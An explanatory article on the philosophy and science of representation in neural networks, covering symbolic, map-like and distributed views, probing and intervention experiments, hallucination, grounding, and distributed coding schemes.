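# How neural networks represent the world: symbols, maps, distributed patterns, or not at all

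## What is being asked when we ask how a neural network represents the world?

An artificial neural network is a computing system that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through many simple calculations on lists of numbers. The network learns the rules for those calculations from examples, rather than having a person write them. Computer scientists, neuroscientists and philosophers routinely say that the numbers computed between input and output *represent* things, such as the edges in a photograph, the subject of a sentence or the position of a city. They mean different things by the word, and some would rather stop using it.

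### Units, layers and activations

A neural network consists of units, the rough counterparts of neurons, arranged in layers. Connections run from the units in one layer to those in the next, and each connection has a number called its weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the arithmetic, which is much the same for every unit. The unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds the products, and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is its activation. For example, a unit that receives the values 2 and 3 over connections with weights 4 and −1 has a sum of 8 − 3 = 5. If its function keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero, its activation is 5. If the second input rises from 3 to 9, the sum falls to −1 and the activation is 0. Each unit does only this kind of calculation. The layers between input and output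 are called hidden layers, and a deep network has several of them.

A network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A training algorithm compares the network's output on an example with the output its designers want, then changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for millions of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with every input, as Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) point out in *Rejecting Cognitivism*. Whatever the network has learned in general is stored in its weights. An *activation pattern* is the set of values that its units take while it processes one particular input, and the dispute about representation is mostly about these patterns.

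Chatbots run on a kind of neural network called a language model, which works on *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the basic training task, in which the model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" a high probability. To produce text, the system picks a likely token, appends it and runs again on the longer text. After the basic training, developers train the model further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from the training task that predicting tokens is *all* that such a model does. Finding out how it predicts them requires looking inside the network.

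The dominant design for language models is the transformer. It starts by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. At this stage the vector for "it" is the same wherever "it" occurs. Each layer then computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the *residual stream*. Some layers work on one token's vector at a time. Attention layers carry information from one token's vector to another's, in proportion to how relevant the tokens are to each other, so that in "The student chose the class because it was easy" the vector at "it" can take up information from "class". The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the final vector.

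A list of numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Two activations fix a point on a sheet of paper, and three fix a point in a room. A layer of a thousand units needs a space of a thousand dimensions, one per unit. Nobody can picture such a space, but distance and direction are calculated in the same way. Every input puts the layer at some point in its space. According to Elhage and colleagues, the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. They also note that one could rotate this whole space, adjust the weights to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. There is therefore no special reason to expect a single entry in the vector to mean anything on its own, and directions and distances are better candidates.

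### Vehicle, content and format

Asking how a neural network represents the world can mean asking what does the representing (the *vehicle*), what it represents (the *content*), or how the representation is organised (the *format*). The mercury in a thermometer is a vehicle, and its content is the temperature. The word "Paris" in print and the same word spoken aloud are different vehicles with the same content. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) takes the distinction between vehicle and content from the philosopher Susan Hurley and connects it with the old worry that a system of symbols can be perfectly consistent internally and still have no connection to anything outside it.

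In a network, the vehicle might be a whole activation pattern, a learned component of it such as a direction in activation space, or a structured memory. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) leaves all three possibilities open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Nicholas Shea has proposed a subtler candidate, the regions of activation space where patterns cluster. Treating these regions as vehicles would make it possible to compare networks with different architectures, which is awkward if the vehicles are particular units.

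The content of a representation is hard to determine. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) discusses cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Their firing correlates with an edge in the image, with the boundary between two objects and with a small element of texture, and correlation alone does not settle which of these the cells represent. Philosophers therefore tend to require more than correlation. In an example from *Representation in large language models* (2025), a street map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it represents the streets and not the ink, because only the streets matter to how its owner uses it.

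Baker and colleagues use vision to illustrate format. The signals that leave the retina already contain the information that the thing in view is, say, a cat, but later stages of the visual system have to reorganise those signals before a simple decoder could extract it. Two systems can hold the same information about the same things in different formats, and so differ a good deal in what they can readily do with it.

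### Four towns, three ways of storing them

Suppose that a system has to keep track of four towns, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Elm. It could hold their positions as sentences:

- Birch is 3 km east of Alder.
- Cedar is 4 km north of Alder.
- Elm is 3 km east of Cedar.

No sentence on the list gives the distance from Alder to Elm. To get it, the system needs rules for combining sentences, which let it work out that Elm is 4 km north and 3 km east of Alder and so, by Pythagoras, 5 km away. But the parts of a sentence recombine freely, and sentences can express "Elm is either east or west of Cedar", which no ordinary map can show because it must place Elm at a single location.

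Alternatively, the system could give each town a pair of coordinates, in kilometres east and north of some crossroads, and use one unit for each coordinate. The towns are then four points in a two-dimensional activation space, and the distances between the points correspond to the distances on the ground. The 5 km from Alder to Elm can be measured directly, without a chain of inference. Correcting Elm's position also updates its distances to all the other towns, whereas correcting one sentence in a list may leave another out of date.

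The system could instead spread the positions over shared units. For a town *x* km east and *y* km north, four units could take the values *x* + 2*y*, 2*x* − *y*, *x* − 2*y* and 2*x* + *y*.

| Town | East, north | Pattern over four shared units |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1, 1 | 3, 1, −1, 3 |
| Birch | 4, 1 | 6, 7, 2, 9 |
| Cedar | 1, 5 | 11, −3, −9, 7 |
| Elm | 4, 5 | 14, 3, −6, 13 |

Here no unit stands for "east" or for a town, but all the information survives. Half the sum of the first and third values is the town's eastward position (for Elm, (14 − 6)/2 = 4). If the first unit is destroyed, a quarter of the sum of the second and fourth values gives the same answer. The distances between these four patterns are the distances between the towns multiplied by the square root of 10, so the patterns are as good a map as the coordinates were.

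*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) tried this on Llama-2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The paper ran place names through the models and saved the residual-stream vector at the last token of each name. This gave, for every layer, a table like the one above, with one row per place and one column per dimension. The paper then fitted a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the columns that comes as close as possible to each place's true latitude, and did the same for longitude. The recipe "add the first and third values and halve the sum" is a simple linear probe. If a probe also works on places that weren't used to fit it, the vectors contain information about location, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

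### Four positions

On the *symbolic* view, a network that handles language or reasoning well does so with symbols, which are representations that stay the same across contexts and can fill different roles in a structure. The same symbol for Anna occurs in "Anna loves Ben" and "Ben loves Anna", and the same rules apply to both. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that a network either implements such a symbol system or fails to explain why people who can think one of those thoughts can also think the other.

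On the *map-like* view, the relations among a network's internal states mirror relations in the world, such as those among places, family members, or the squares of a game board. The psychologist Edward Tolman used the term "cognitive maps" to explain how rats find new routes through a maze; in AI the more common term is "world model". Millière and Buckner note that some mirroring is easy to find between almost any two collections of things, so the view also requires that the system's success depend on the mirroring.

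On the *distributed* view, many units together carry each item, and each unit helps to carry many items. This contrasts with the "grandmother neuron", an imaginary cell that fires when, and only when, a person thinks of their grandmother. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce written English, had one characteristic pattern across all its hidden units for vowels and another for consonants, rather than a separate unit for each. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) traces the use of this idea in neural networks to Geoffrey Hinton in 1986, and suggests that one can regard every layer of a deep network as a distributed representation.

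Beckmann and colleagues deny that neural networks represent anything. They argue that activation patterns are states that arise while a network solves its task and do not stand for anything. Engineers do successfully feed one network's activations to another as a "representation" of an image, but on this view the activations represent the image only for the engineer. The argument draws on phenomenology, the philosophical tradition that begins from careful description of lived experience and that Hubert Dreyfus used to criticize the AI of his day.

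These four options answer more than one question. "Distributed" describes vehicles, while "symbolic" and "map-like" describe a format. The four-unit pattern for the towns is both distributed and map-like, and sentences could be spread over shared units in a similar way. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, report something close to this in working models. They supplied short family histories ("Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol"), edited the vectors inside the models, and concluded from the changed answers that the models combine a name with its role in the family roughly by adding one vector to another. They call the resulting organisation a cognitive map, and also say that it approximates a classical symbol-processing machine. Only the denial that networks represent the world conflicts with all the other options, and even that conflict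 may be limited, because Beckmann and colleagues define a representation, in the theory they reject, as a symbol that stands for an entity in the world, and a defender of maps may reject that theory too.

### How the argument got here

The idea that thinking requires an inner stand-in for the world is older than AI. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry a small-scale model of reality in its head and try out actions on it. From the 1950s this idea developed into *cognitivism*, the doctrine that cognition consists of manipulating symbols according to rules. Its template was the digital computer, in which a programmer decides what a one or a zero in a given cell stands for. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, answered questions about blocks on a table using a model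 its author had built by hand. Such models did not scale to messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, remarking that "the world is its own best model".

Connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks, flourished between about 1980 and 1995. Connectionists held that a network stores information in its weights, not in strings of symbols. They disagreed about what this meant for cognitivism. Radicals wanted to abandon symbols altogether, while others thought that the brain's network implements a symbol processor, much as circuits implement a program. The networks of the time had one or two hidden layers. When it became practical to train networks with many more layers in the 2010s, the old vocabulary of representation returned, and a much-cited 2015 survey by Yann LeCun and colleagues introduced deep networks as machines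 that automatically discover the representations they need. Beckmann and colleagues see this as a return to cognitivism. That conclusion seems hasty, because Baker and colleagues find that people in machine learning often use "representation" to mean only an internal state that carries information about the input, which does not commit them to symbols.

### What hangs on it when a model is wrong

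A *hallucination* is a fluent output that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that, when asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, names Haruki Murakami and praises his novels of alienation and surrealism. The winner was Jon Fosse. The term's meaning has varied by task. In machine translation it meant output unrelated to the source text, while in summarisation it covered anything the source did not support, even if true. Suppose a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. This reply is correct by the standards of general question-answering but a hallucination by those of summarisation.

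Liu and colleagues want evaluators to specify the "world" they check an answer against, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. They define hallucination as inaccurate internal world modelling that shows in the output. Their formal test, however, inspects only the output. An answer hallucinates if it makes at least one claim that is false of the specified world, so even a system with no internal model of anything could hallucinate by this test. The word "internal" in the definition suggests an explanation for these errors, but the test only identifies them.

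The explanation of the error depends on which view of representation is right. Perhaps the model that named Murakami had an internal state that represented the wrong man as the prize's winner. If so, an engineer who found and corrected that state should see the answer change. Perhaps the state was right and something went wrong between it and the words. But if the name came from what Quanta Magazine calls "bags of heuristics", disconnected rules of thumb that usually give passable answers, there may be no false belief-like state to find and correct.

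## When does an activation pattern count as representing something?

Every activation pattern between a network's input and its output depends on the input and affects the output. If that were enough for representation, every such pattern would represent something, and the claim that a model represents grammar or geography would hardly be worth testing. The philosopher William Ramsey complains that machine learning practitioners use roughly this standard when they call almost any causal intermediary a representation, and he describes the result as "an utterly vacuous outlook".

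In *What does it mean to represent?*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) give the example of a row of falling dominoes. The fall of the second tile indicates that the first has fallen, and it also knocks over the third. But the fall of the second tile is enough to explain the fall of the third, so saying that the second tile "represents" the first adds nothing to the explanation.

### Four conditions

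In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Cameron Yetman proposes a stricter notion. An internal state R of a system S represents a feature z if:

- R carries information about z;
- S can exploit that information, meaning that S's behaviour towards z can depend on R in a way that fits what R is about;
- exploiting it enables S to behave robustly where z is concerned;
- R plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

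Yetman claims that the four conditions are jointly sufficient but leaves open whether each is necessary. A street map fails the second condition if its owner can use it only to soak up spilled milk. "Robustly" means that the behaviour would survive small changes in circumstances, including changes that never happen. In an example Yetman borrows from Nicholas Shea, a squirrel gets to a bird feeder whatever the obstacles. A purely physical explanation would have to differ for each route. The explanation that the squirrel has a goal and a sense of the feeder's location covers all the routes, which is the advantage of talking about representations.

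For the first condition Yetman uses mutual information, which measures how far knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

H(z) is the entropy of z, the average surprise at finding out its value. H(z | R) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows R. Let z be the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, in a collection where half the subjects are singular and half plural. Its entropy is then 1 bit. Suppose that some activation is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones 90% of the time, and errs equally often in both directions. The remaining uncertainty is

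H(z | R) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so the sign of the activation carries about 0.53 bits of information about number. A 90% match gives only about half of the available information. A perfect match would give 1 bit, a 50% match nothing, and a 60% match about 0.03 bits.

Yetman's condition requires only that the mutual information be above zero, so 0.03 bits satisfies it. An activation whose sign is wrong 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits, because reversing the sign would make it right 90% of the time. Mutual information is also symmetrical, so the subject's number carries as much information about the activation as the activation carries about the number. But nobody would say that the subject of a sentence represents a model's activations. Whether an activation counts as a representation therefore depends mostly on the other three conditions.

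*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) had already proposed three criteria. The activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. The first two are close to Yetman's conditions, except that Harding ties representation to a particular task. Yetman objects that a map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. This seems right as an account of why we attribute representations. But experimenters have to pick a task, so in practice the evidence for a general claim is a collection of results about particular tasks.

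### Following grammatical number through a model

One test of a language model is whether it gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The subject, "keys", is plural, but the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular and could mislead a model that relied on closeness. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) used a test of this kind to study BERT, an early transformer language model from Google.

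To find out how the model passes the test, a researcher can train a probe on the activation patterns at one layer, as in the study of place names. This probe learns to tell singular subjects from plural ones. If it works on new sentences, the patterns carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, warns that it is "less obvious" what follows from good probe performance, which researchers have taken as evidence of the quality of a model's representations, of how readable the information in them is, or of how easily it can be extracted. A powerful probe might recover the whole sentence from the activations and compute the subject's number itself, in which case the grammatical skill would belong to the probe. Researchers therefore prefer small, simple probes, and Harding suggests choosing the smallest successful probe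 from each of several families. Researchers can also give the probe a control task that it could do well on only by memorising the answers, and distrust any probe that succeeds.

A simple probe can also detect the wrong feature. If the subject is the first noun in every training sentence, a probe trained to detect whether the subject is plural may instead detect whether the first noun is plural. Yetman replies that such a probe has still found information about the subject, if only indirectly. That is true, but it doesn't show which of the two features the model responds to. A probe's failure also doesn't show that the information is absent, because the probe may be too simple to extract it.

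As with the place names, a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information. Testing that requires an intervention. Suppose, for simplicity, that a layer has only two units and that the first is about +3 for plural subjects and −3 for singular ones. "The keys to the cabinet" produces the pattern (3, 1). A researcher can erase the information by setting the first value to zero, which gives (0, 1), or flip it, which gives (−3, 1). In a real model, the direction the probe finds usually runs across many units. To erase the information, the researcher subtracts the part of each vector that lies along that direction, and often repeats this for further directions, because several may carry the same information.

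If the model was using this state, erasing it should make the model much worse at choosing between "is" and "are", and flipping it should make "is" more likely than "are". Flipping is the stronger test because almost any damage could make a model worse at grammar, but few kinds would make it reliably choose the singular verb and leave the rest of the sentence in order. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe the same test on the prompt "I ate these". An unedited model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If changing the state at "these" from plural to singular makes "apple" more likely, the model was using that state.

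Millière and Buckner report that when researchers removed information about grammatical number from a model's activations, the model got worse at subject–verb agreement. They take this as strong evidence that the model was using the information.

Interventions can mislead too. The direction for number may also encode another property, such as whether the noun refers to a living thing. If erasing that direction impairs the model, nobody can tell which lost property was responsible. Harding proposes a control in which probes for the other properties must produce roughly the same results before and after the edit. A model may also hold the same information in two places, so that erasing one copy changes nothing even though the model uses both. Yetman compares this to a house struck by lightning during a kitchen fire, where either would have burned it down. Researchers can test for such redundancy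 by rerunning the model on the same sentence with one copy erased, then the other, then both.

### Why a representation must be able to be wrong

Millière and Buckner argue that even if that number passes all of these tests, it doesn't yet count as a representation, because a representation must be able to be wrong. Suppose a frog has a neural state that flies set off, and occasionally a bee sets it off too. If the state represented whatever causes it, it would represent flies-or-bees, and a frog that snapped at a bee would have made no mistake. The same would be true of anything else that set it off, so the state could never be wrong, and it would be no different from an ordinary effect of its causes.

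The same problem affects the activation that matches the subject's number 90% of the time. The figure of 0.53 bits is the same whether the activation represents the subject's number and is wrong one time in ten, or perfectly indicates something else, such as the number of the first noun.

The usual solution appeals to function. A state represents what it is *supposed* to respond to, and its history determines what that is. Frogs have this state because it helped their ancestors catch flies, and bees had nothing to do with its survival. Shea counts both learning and natural selection among the stabilising processes that can give a state its function. Training a neural network tends to preserve weights that help reduce error. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that biological mutations are random, while training pushes the weights towards lower error. They think this difference doesn't matter,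 because both processes create a standard by which a state can do its job well or badly.

Training on English text rewards a model for predicting the correct verb form, which often depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. An internal state that tracks the subject's number therefore plausibly has the function of doing so. If it does, the state is in error when it takes its "plural" value for a singular subject, and researchers can check whether the model tends to choose the wrong verb form when this happens.

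Function doesn't always single out one content, however. Goldstein and Levinstein cite Karen Neander's view that the corresponding state in toads represents small, dark, moving objects, because toads that responded to such objects caught more flies. On this view, a toad that snaps at a dot moving across a screen has represented the dot correctly, but if the state represents flies, the toad has misrepresented the dot. Both accounts rest on the same evolutionary history. Likewise, if the subject were the first noun in every training sentence, training would have rewarded tracking the subject and tracking the first noun equally, so the training history couldn't determine which one the state was for.

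Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya reject this approach because, they argue, a system's history lies outside the system and so can't affect what it does now. On the historical view, if a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained network, the two networks would behave identically, but only the trained one would represent anything. They propose instead that a system represents something only if it could discover its own mistake, as a person who mistakes a rope for a snake can by looking again. By this standard, a simple feed-forward network that classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old has made a mistake only from an observer's point of view, because the wrinkles it detected were there.

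The argument shows that history isn't part of the mechanism, but a defender of functions can accept that. The activation causes the results, and the history determines which of them count as failures. Similarly, a heart that stops has failed at what hearts are for, whether or not it can detect that it has stopped.

One of Harding's criteria for representation is that misrepresentation must be possible. Yetman leaves this out because an accurate representation can lead to failure and an inaccurate one to success. A driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that has the highways right and everything else wrong, while someone who reads an accurate map back to front will reliably get lost. These examples show that misrepresentation alone doesn't explain failure. But calling one map mostly inaccurate and the other accurate makes sense only if maps can be wrong, so the examples don't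 seem to undermine Harding's criterion.

### Could a model just be looking things up?

A model might produce good answers without representing anything in this sense if it had stored enough of them. A look-up table is a list that pairs inputs with outputs. A multiplication table up to 12 × 12 contains 144 correct answers but can't answer 13 × 12. A *stochastic* look-up table holds several possible outputs for an input and picks one at random, weighted by how often each occurred in the training data. In the 2021 paper that popularized the phrase "stochastic parrots", Emily Bender and colleagues described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". Yetman notes that this might describe only the task of predicting text. If it is a claim about how models perform that task, it is the look-up hypothesis. If that hypothesis were true, a state that tracked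 whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural would play no role in producing the output.

No system could store a table of every possible input. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, calculates that a photograph of his cat, with about 1.5 million pixels and 256 shades of grey, is one of 256 to the power of 1,542,984 possible images, far more than there are atoms in the universe. He concludes that a system can cope with the world only if its internal states reflect the world's structure. But the sceptic's argument about language models doesn't require a complete table, only that a model has stored a great many examples and receives questions that resemble them.

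Yetman's case against the hypothesis therefore rests on tests with unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or the layout of the board. At its best, 99.99% of the moves it proposed were legal. They then trained it again, leaving out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and tested it on the full range of games. Its moves were still legal 99.98% of the time. The missing games did resemble the others in a sense, since the four openings are mirror images or rotations of one another. But a table of move sequences couldn't exploit that symmetry, because the sequences are different.

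Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, sixty examples that paired colour names with the three numbers computers use to specify colours. They then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time, against 13% when the experimenters had shuffled the pairings at random. They also rotated the colours, so that every name had the wrong numbers but the relations among the colours were unchanged. The model still scored 36%, which is evidence against memorisation, because its training data are unlikely to have contained the rotated pairings. These scores are modest, partly because an answer like "wine" counted as wrong if the expected name was "dark red".

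In a third experiment, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 9 + 5 = 2. At first the network got every training example right but did badly on new sums, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it did well on new sums too. The researchers found that it had learned a general procedure and then discarded what it had memorised. The same network can evidently do both, so we have to ask separately for each task whether a model is looking up the answer.

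The best reply is that a model retrieves stored items that *resemble* the input, rather than only exact matches, and so can handle new cases. Yetman illustrates this with a toy English-to-French translator that sorts words by their pairs of adjacent letters. It has stored "kitten" with *chaton*. The word "kitty" isn't stored, but it shares *ki*, *it* and *tt* with "kitten", so the translator correctly outputs *chaton*. Yetman responds that this isn't an alternative to representation, since the translator compares new words with stored representations of letter pairs.

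The response is fair, but it concedes a lot. "Kitchen" also shares three letter pairs with "kitten" (*ki*, *it* and *en*), so the translator would treat "kitchen" as a word for a young cat. If the translator represents anything, it represents spelling. A sceptic could accept that language models have representations in this sense but insist that they represent only superficial features that happen to accompany the ones we care about. Millière and Buckner describe a position like this, on which models do well on inputs close to their training examples and fail on inputs further away. Its supporters can point to models that solve a problem and then fail when someone rewords it slightly.

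Yetman's third condition was meant to exclude shortcuts because they aren't robust, but robustness comes in degrees. When asked whether one sentence follows from another, BERT sometimes relied on whether the second sentence used only words from the first. This rule works on many standard tests, but it also implies that "The lawyer thanked the judge" follows from "The judge thanked the lawyer". Yetman accepts that whether such behaviour counts as robust depends on the range of cases one wants to explain. A model's performance on new inputs can't by itself establish whether it represents something. A driver who reaches an unfamiliar school may have used a map, but may also have tried every street or habitually turned right. The interventions on grammatical number are therefore better evidence than any score.

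An argument by elimination also has to consider every serious alternative. Yetman considers look-up the only serious rival to representation, but Beckmann and colleagues, who deny that networks represent anything, don't think that networks are look-up tables either.

### Can a model trained on text represent anything else?

Training on text obviously rewards a model for tracking grammatical number, which is a property of language. It is less obvious that the same training could produce a state that represents coconuts. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) retells the thought experiment that Bender and Alexander Koller used in 2020 to argue that it couldn't. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A super-intelligent octopus listens in.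 It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts B off and starts answering A in B's place. When A mentions coconuts, the octopus sends back the sort of thing B would have said. Yet it has never encountered a coconut and has no way of connecting the signal with one. Bender and Koller think a model trained only on text is in the same position.

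Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the connection may be indirect. Cats cause people to write about cats, and the writing shapes the model. A barometer represents a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading, since a drop in air pressure causes both. Williams sees a significant hurdle, because words often occur without the things they stand for. People write about absent friends, future holidays and dragons, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby.

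Goldstein and Levinstein decline to give a verdict on the octopus. It clearly carries information about the islands, but whether it meets the other conditions depends on its internal states. They seem right to withhold a verdict, because the dispute is about those states and the story describes only how the octopus behaves. An octopus clever enough to work out what kind of world would produce such messages might well have an internal state that stands for coconuts.

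Patrick Butlin's doubt, which Millière and Buckner report, is harder to answer because it concerns function. Even if a model's states carry information about coconuts, training on next-token prediction doesn't seem to give them the function of carrying it. This training rewards the model for matching the text, even where most writers repeat the same mistake. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that keeping track of the world can be a means of predicting text, because some grasp of physics helps a model predict a physics textbook. That explains why such states might arise, but next-token training still rewards matching the textbook where it gets the physics wrong.

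Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière focus instead on the later stages of training. When developers fine-tune a model on people's ratings of its answers, and the raters prefer factually accurate answers, training favours internal states that contribute to accuracy. Such states can acquire the function of representing the world. A state that leads the model to give the wrong capital of Australia then fails by a standard that concerns Australia, not just text about it. Mollo and Millière conclude that a model needs neither a body nor a camera to represent the world, and that having them wouldn't be enough. Goldstein and Levinstein disagree, because they think that models trained on images as well as text gain some of the connection that the octopus lacks. If function is what matters, Mollo and Millière have the stronger position, since a model that learns only to match pictures with captions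 has only that function, even though it takes in images. Williams explores a different route to representation, through internal structures that mirror the world and that the model uses.

Mollo and Millière's answer is weakest in its reliance on raters, who can reward only what *seems* accurate. Fine-tuning may therefore select states for tracking what is true or for tracking what raters will accept. Where the raters are right, we can't tell which, just as with the fly and the bee. Developers can avoid this problem when a program can check the answer, for instance by running code the model wrote, but no program can check most of what people ask about the world.

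## What does it mean for a representation to be distributed?

If a language model represents whether a subject is plural, the simplest way to do so would be with something like a grandmother neuron, a unit reserved for a single item. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this a local representation and compares it with a distributed one, in which items share units. A network with distributed representations may still reserve different groups of units for very different jobs, such as mental images and sentence structure, with items sharing units within each group.

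### What sharing units buys

Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. In a local scheme, training strengthens the connections from the chimpanzee unit, and nothing changes for gorillas. In a distributed scheme, the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas share many active units, so the same training also makes the network predict that gorillas like onions. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans don't, training weakens the connections from the units that all apes share. The association with onions then depends on the units that set chimpanzees apart, without anyone having to write a rule about when to generalise from one ape to another.

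The same benefit explains why language models use vectors for words. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* repeats an old calculation that a model of every possible ten-word sequence, with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, could need 10⁵⁰ separate parameters. A model that gives related words similar vectors can apply what it learns from one sentence to many others that were not in its training data.

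Sharing also makes it easier to add a new item. In a local scheme, the network needs a spare unit that already has the right connections. Hinton and colleagues imagine a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others. The chance that even one of them is connected to all six units in a particular set is one in a million. A distributed network only has to make small changes to many existing connections until a new pattern becomes stable.

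To see how damage affects a network, Hinton and colleagues trained a small one to link 20 three-letter strings with 20 randomly chosen meanings through a middle layer of 20 units. After long training, it produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing one middle unit typically made the network slightly less reliable on several words, rather than wiping out any single word. With one unit removed, it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, and in 83 of those it produced exactly the meaning of another word. Hinton and colleagues compare these 83 errors to a reading disorder in which a patient shown "peach" may say "apricot".

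They then added noise to every connection in the middle layer, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. When they retrained the network on all but a few of the words, its performance on the omitted words improved too. Every connection had helped to store every word, so retraining on some of the words removed noise that affected all of them.

The 83 swapped meanings are a case of *interference*, in which storing one item disturbs another. Interference has the same cause as generalisation, and which term applies depends only on the task. It is useful for a network that learns something about chimpanzees to change its predictions about gorillas, but harmful if learning about one telephone number changes another. Interference is also an obvious candidate explanation for a network's false answers.

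### Coarse coding

Distribution can also let a fixed number of units distinguish more positions. Suppose 100 units have to record where a dot is in a square one metre across. If each unit covers one cell of a 10 × 10 grid, a dot moving straight across the square produces ten different patterns. In *coarse coding*, each unit instead responds to a larger circular zone, and the zones overlap. Each unit locates the dot less precisely, but the pattern changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of any zone. If the zones have a radius of 10 cm and random centres, the dot passes through about 20 of them, and entering and leaving each one makes about 40 changes. With a radius of 20 cm, there are about 80.

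For items that take *k* numbers to describe, Hinton and colleagues show that accuracy is proportional to *nr*<sup>*k*−1</sup>, where *n* is the number of units and *r* is the radius of their zones. An edge in three-dimensional space takes six numbers, so doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate, though most people would guess that it makes the code less accurate.

However, coarse coding works only when few items are present at once, a limit that recurs in almost everything that follows. If the square contains twenty dots, nearly every large zone contains one, so nearly every unit is active regardless of where the dots are. Hinton and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the zones should be about as wide as the gaps between dots.

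They found the same condition in a harder case, the link between a word's spelling and its meaning, where similar inputs often need unrelated outputs. Suppose that each middle unit responds to a whole set of words and sends a signal to every property that any word in its set has. A property registers only if all the active middle units signal it. The word's real properties always pass this test. A false one passes only if every active unit happens to cover some other word that has it. If each word activates *u* units, each unit covers *w* words, and a fraction *p* of words have the property, the probability of a false positive is

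[1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*w*−1</sup>]<sup>*u*</sup>.

With *u* = 10, *w* = 80 and *p* = 0.01, the chance of a false positive is about 0.24%, even though there are eight words for every middle unit. If a fifth of all words had the property, a false positive would be practically certain.

### Van Gelder's stronger sense

The philosopher Tim van Gelder thought people used "distributed" for too many things. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* describes his objections. If the word only means that each item takes up many units, then a mental image counts, since it is supposed to extend over a large area of cortex. Coarse coding doesn't set distributed representations apart either, because overlapping circles in a Venn diagram also locate an item by the sets it belongs to.

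Van Gelder therefore required that different items use the same resources. His doctoral thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989), describes a scheme in which a single point in the space of possible representations stands for many things at once. The connections in the 20-word network fit this description well, because one setting of the weights stores all the words and no connection belongs to "peach" in particular. Hinton's definition is looser, because it allows two items to share only some of their units. Van Gelder also argued in *Why distributed representation is inherently non-symbolic* (1990) that distribution excludes symbols, whereas Hinton and colleagues had offered it as a way of implementing symbolic schemes.

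Van Gelder accepted that sharing comes in degrees, which makes his definition hard to use as a dividing line. LibreTexts objects that old-fashioned feature lists share resources too, since one entry for "has four legs" can serve for both dogs and tables. How far a given network shares its units has to be measured, as Medler, Dawson and Kingstone did in 2005 with a network they had trained on a logic problem. They removed its 16 hidden units one at a time and found that training had given some units more local roles than others. The more local a unit's role, the more severe and specific the loss when it was removed.

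### Two kinds of economy

In *Distributed Representations*, a note named after Hinton's chapter, Olah (2023) argues that the term covers two competing strategies. For example, a network might have to represent four shapes in four colours, using units that are either on or off.

If a network has to represent every combination of four colours and four shapes, it needs 16 units when each combination has its own unit. With composition, it has one unit for each colour and one for each shape, so it needs only eight, and a red circle switches on two of them. Four on/off units are also enough, because they have 16 possible patterns, one for each combination. This is the extreme form of what Olah calls superposition.

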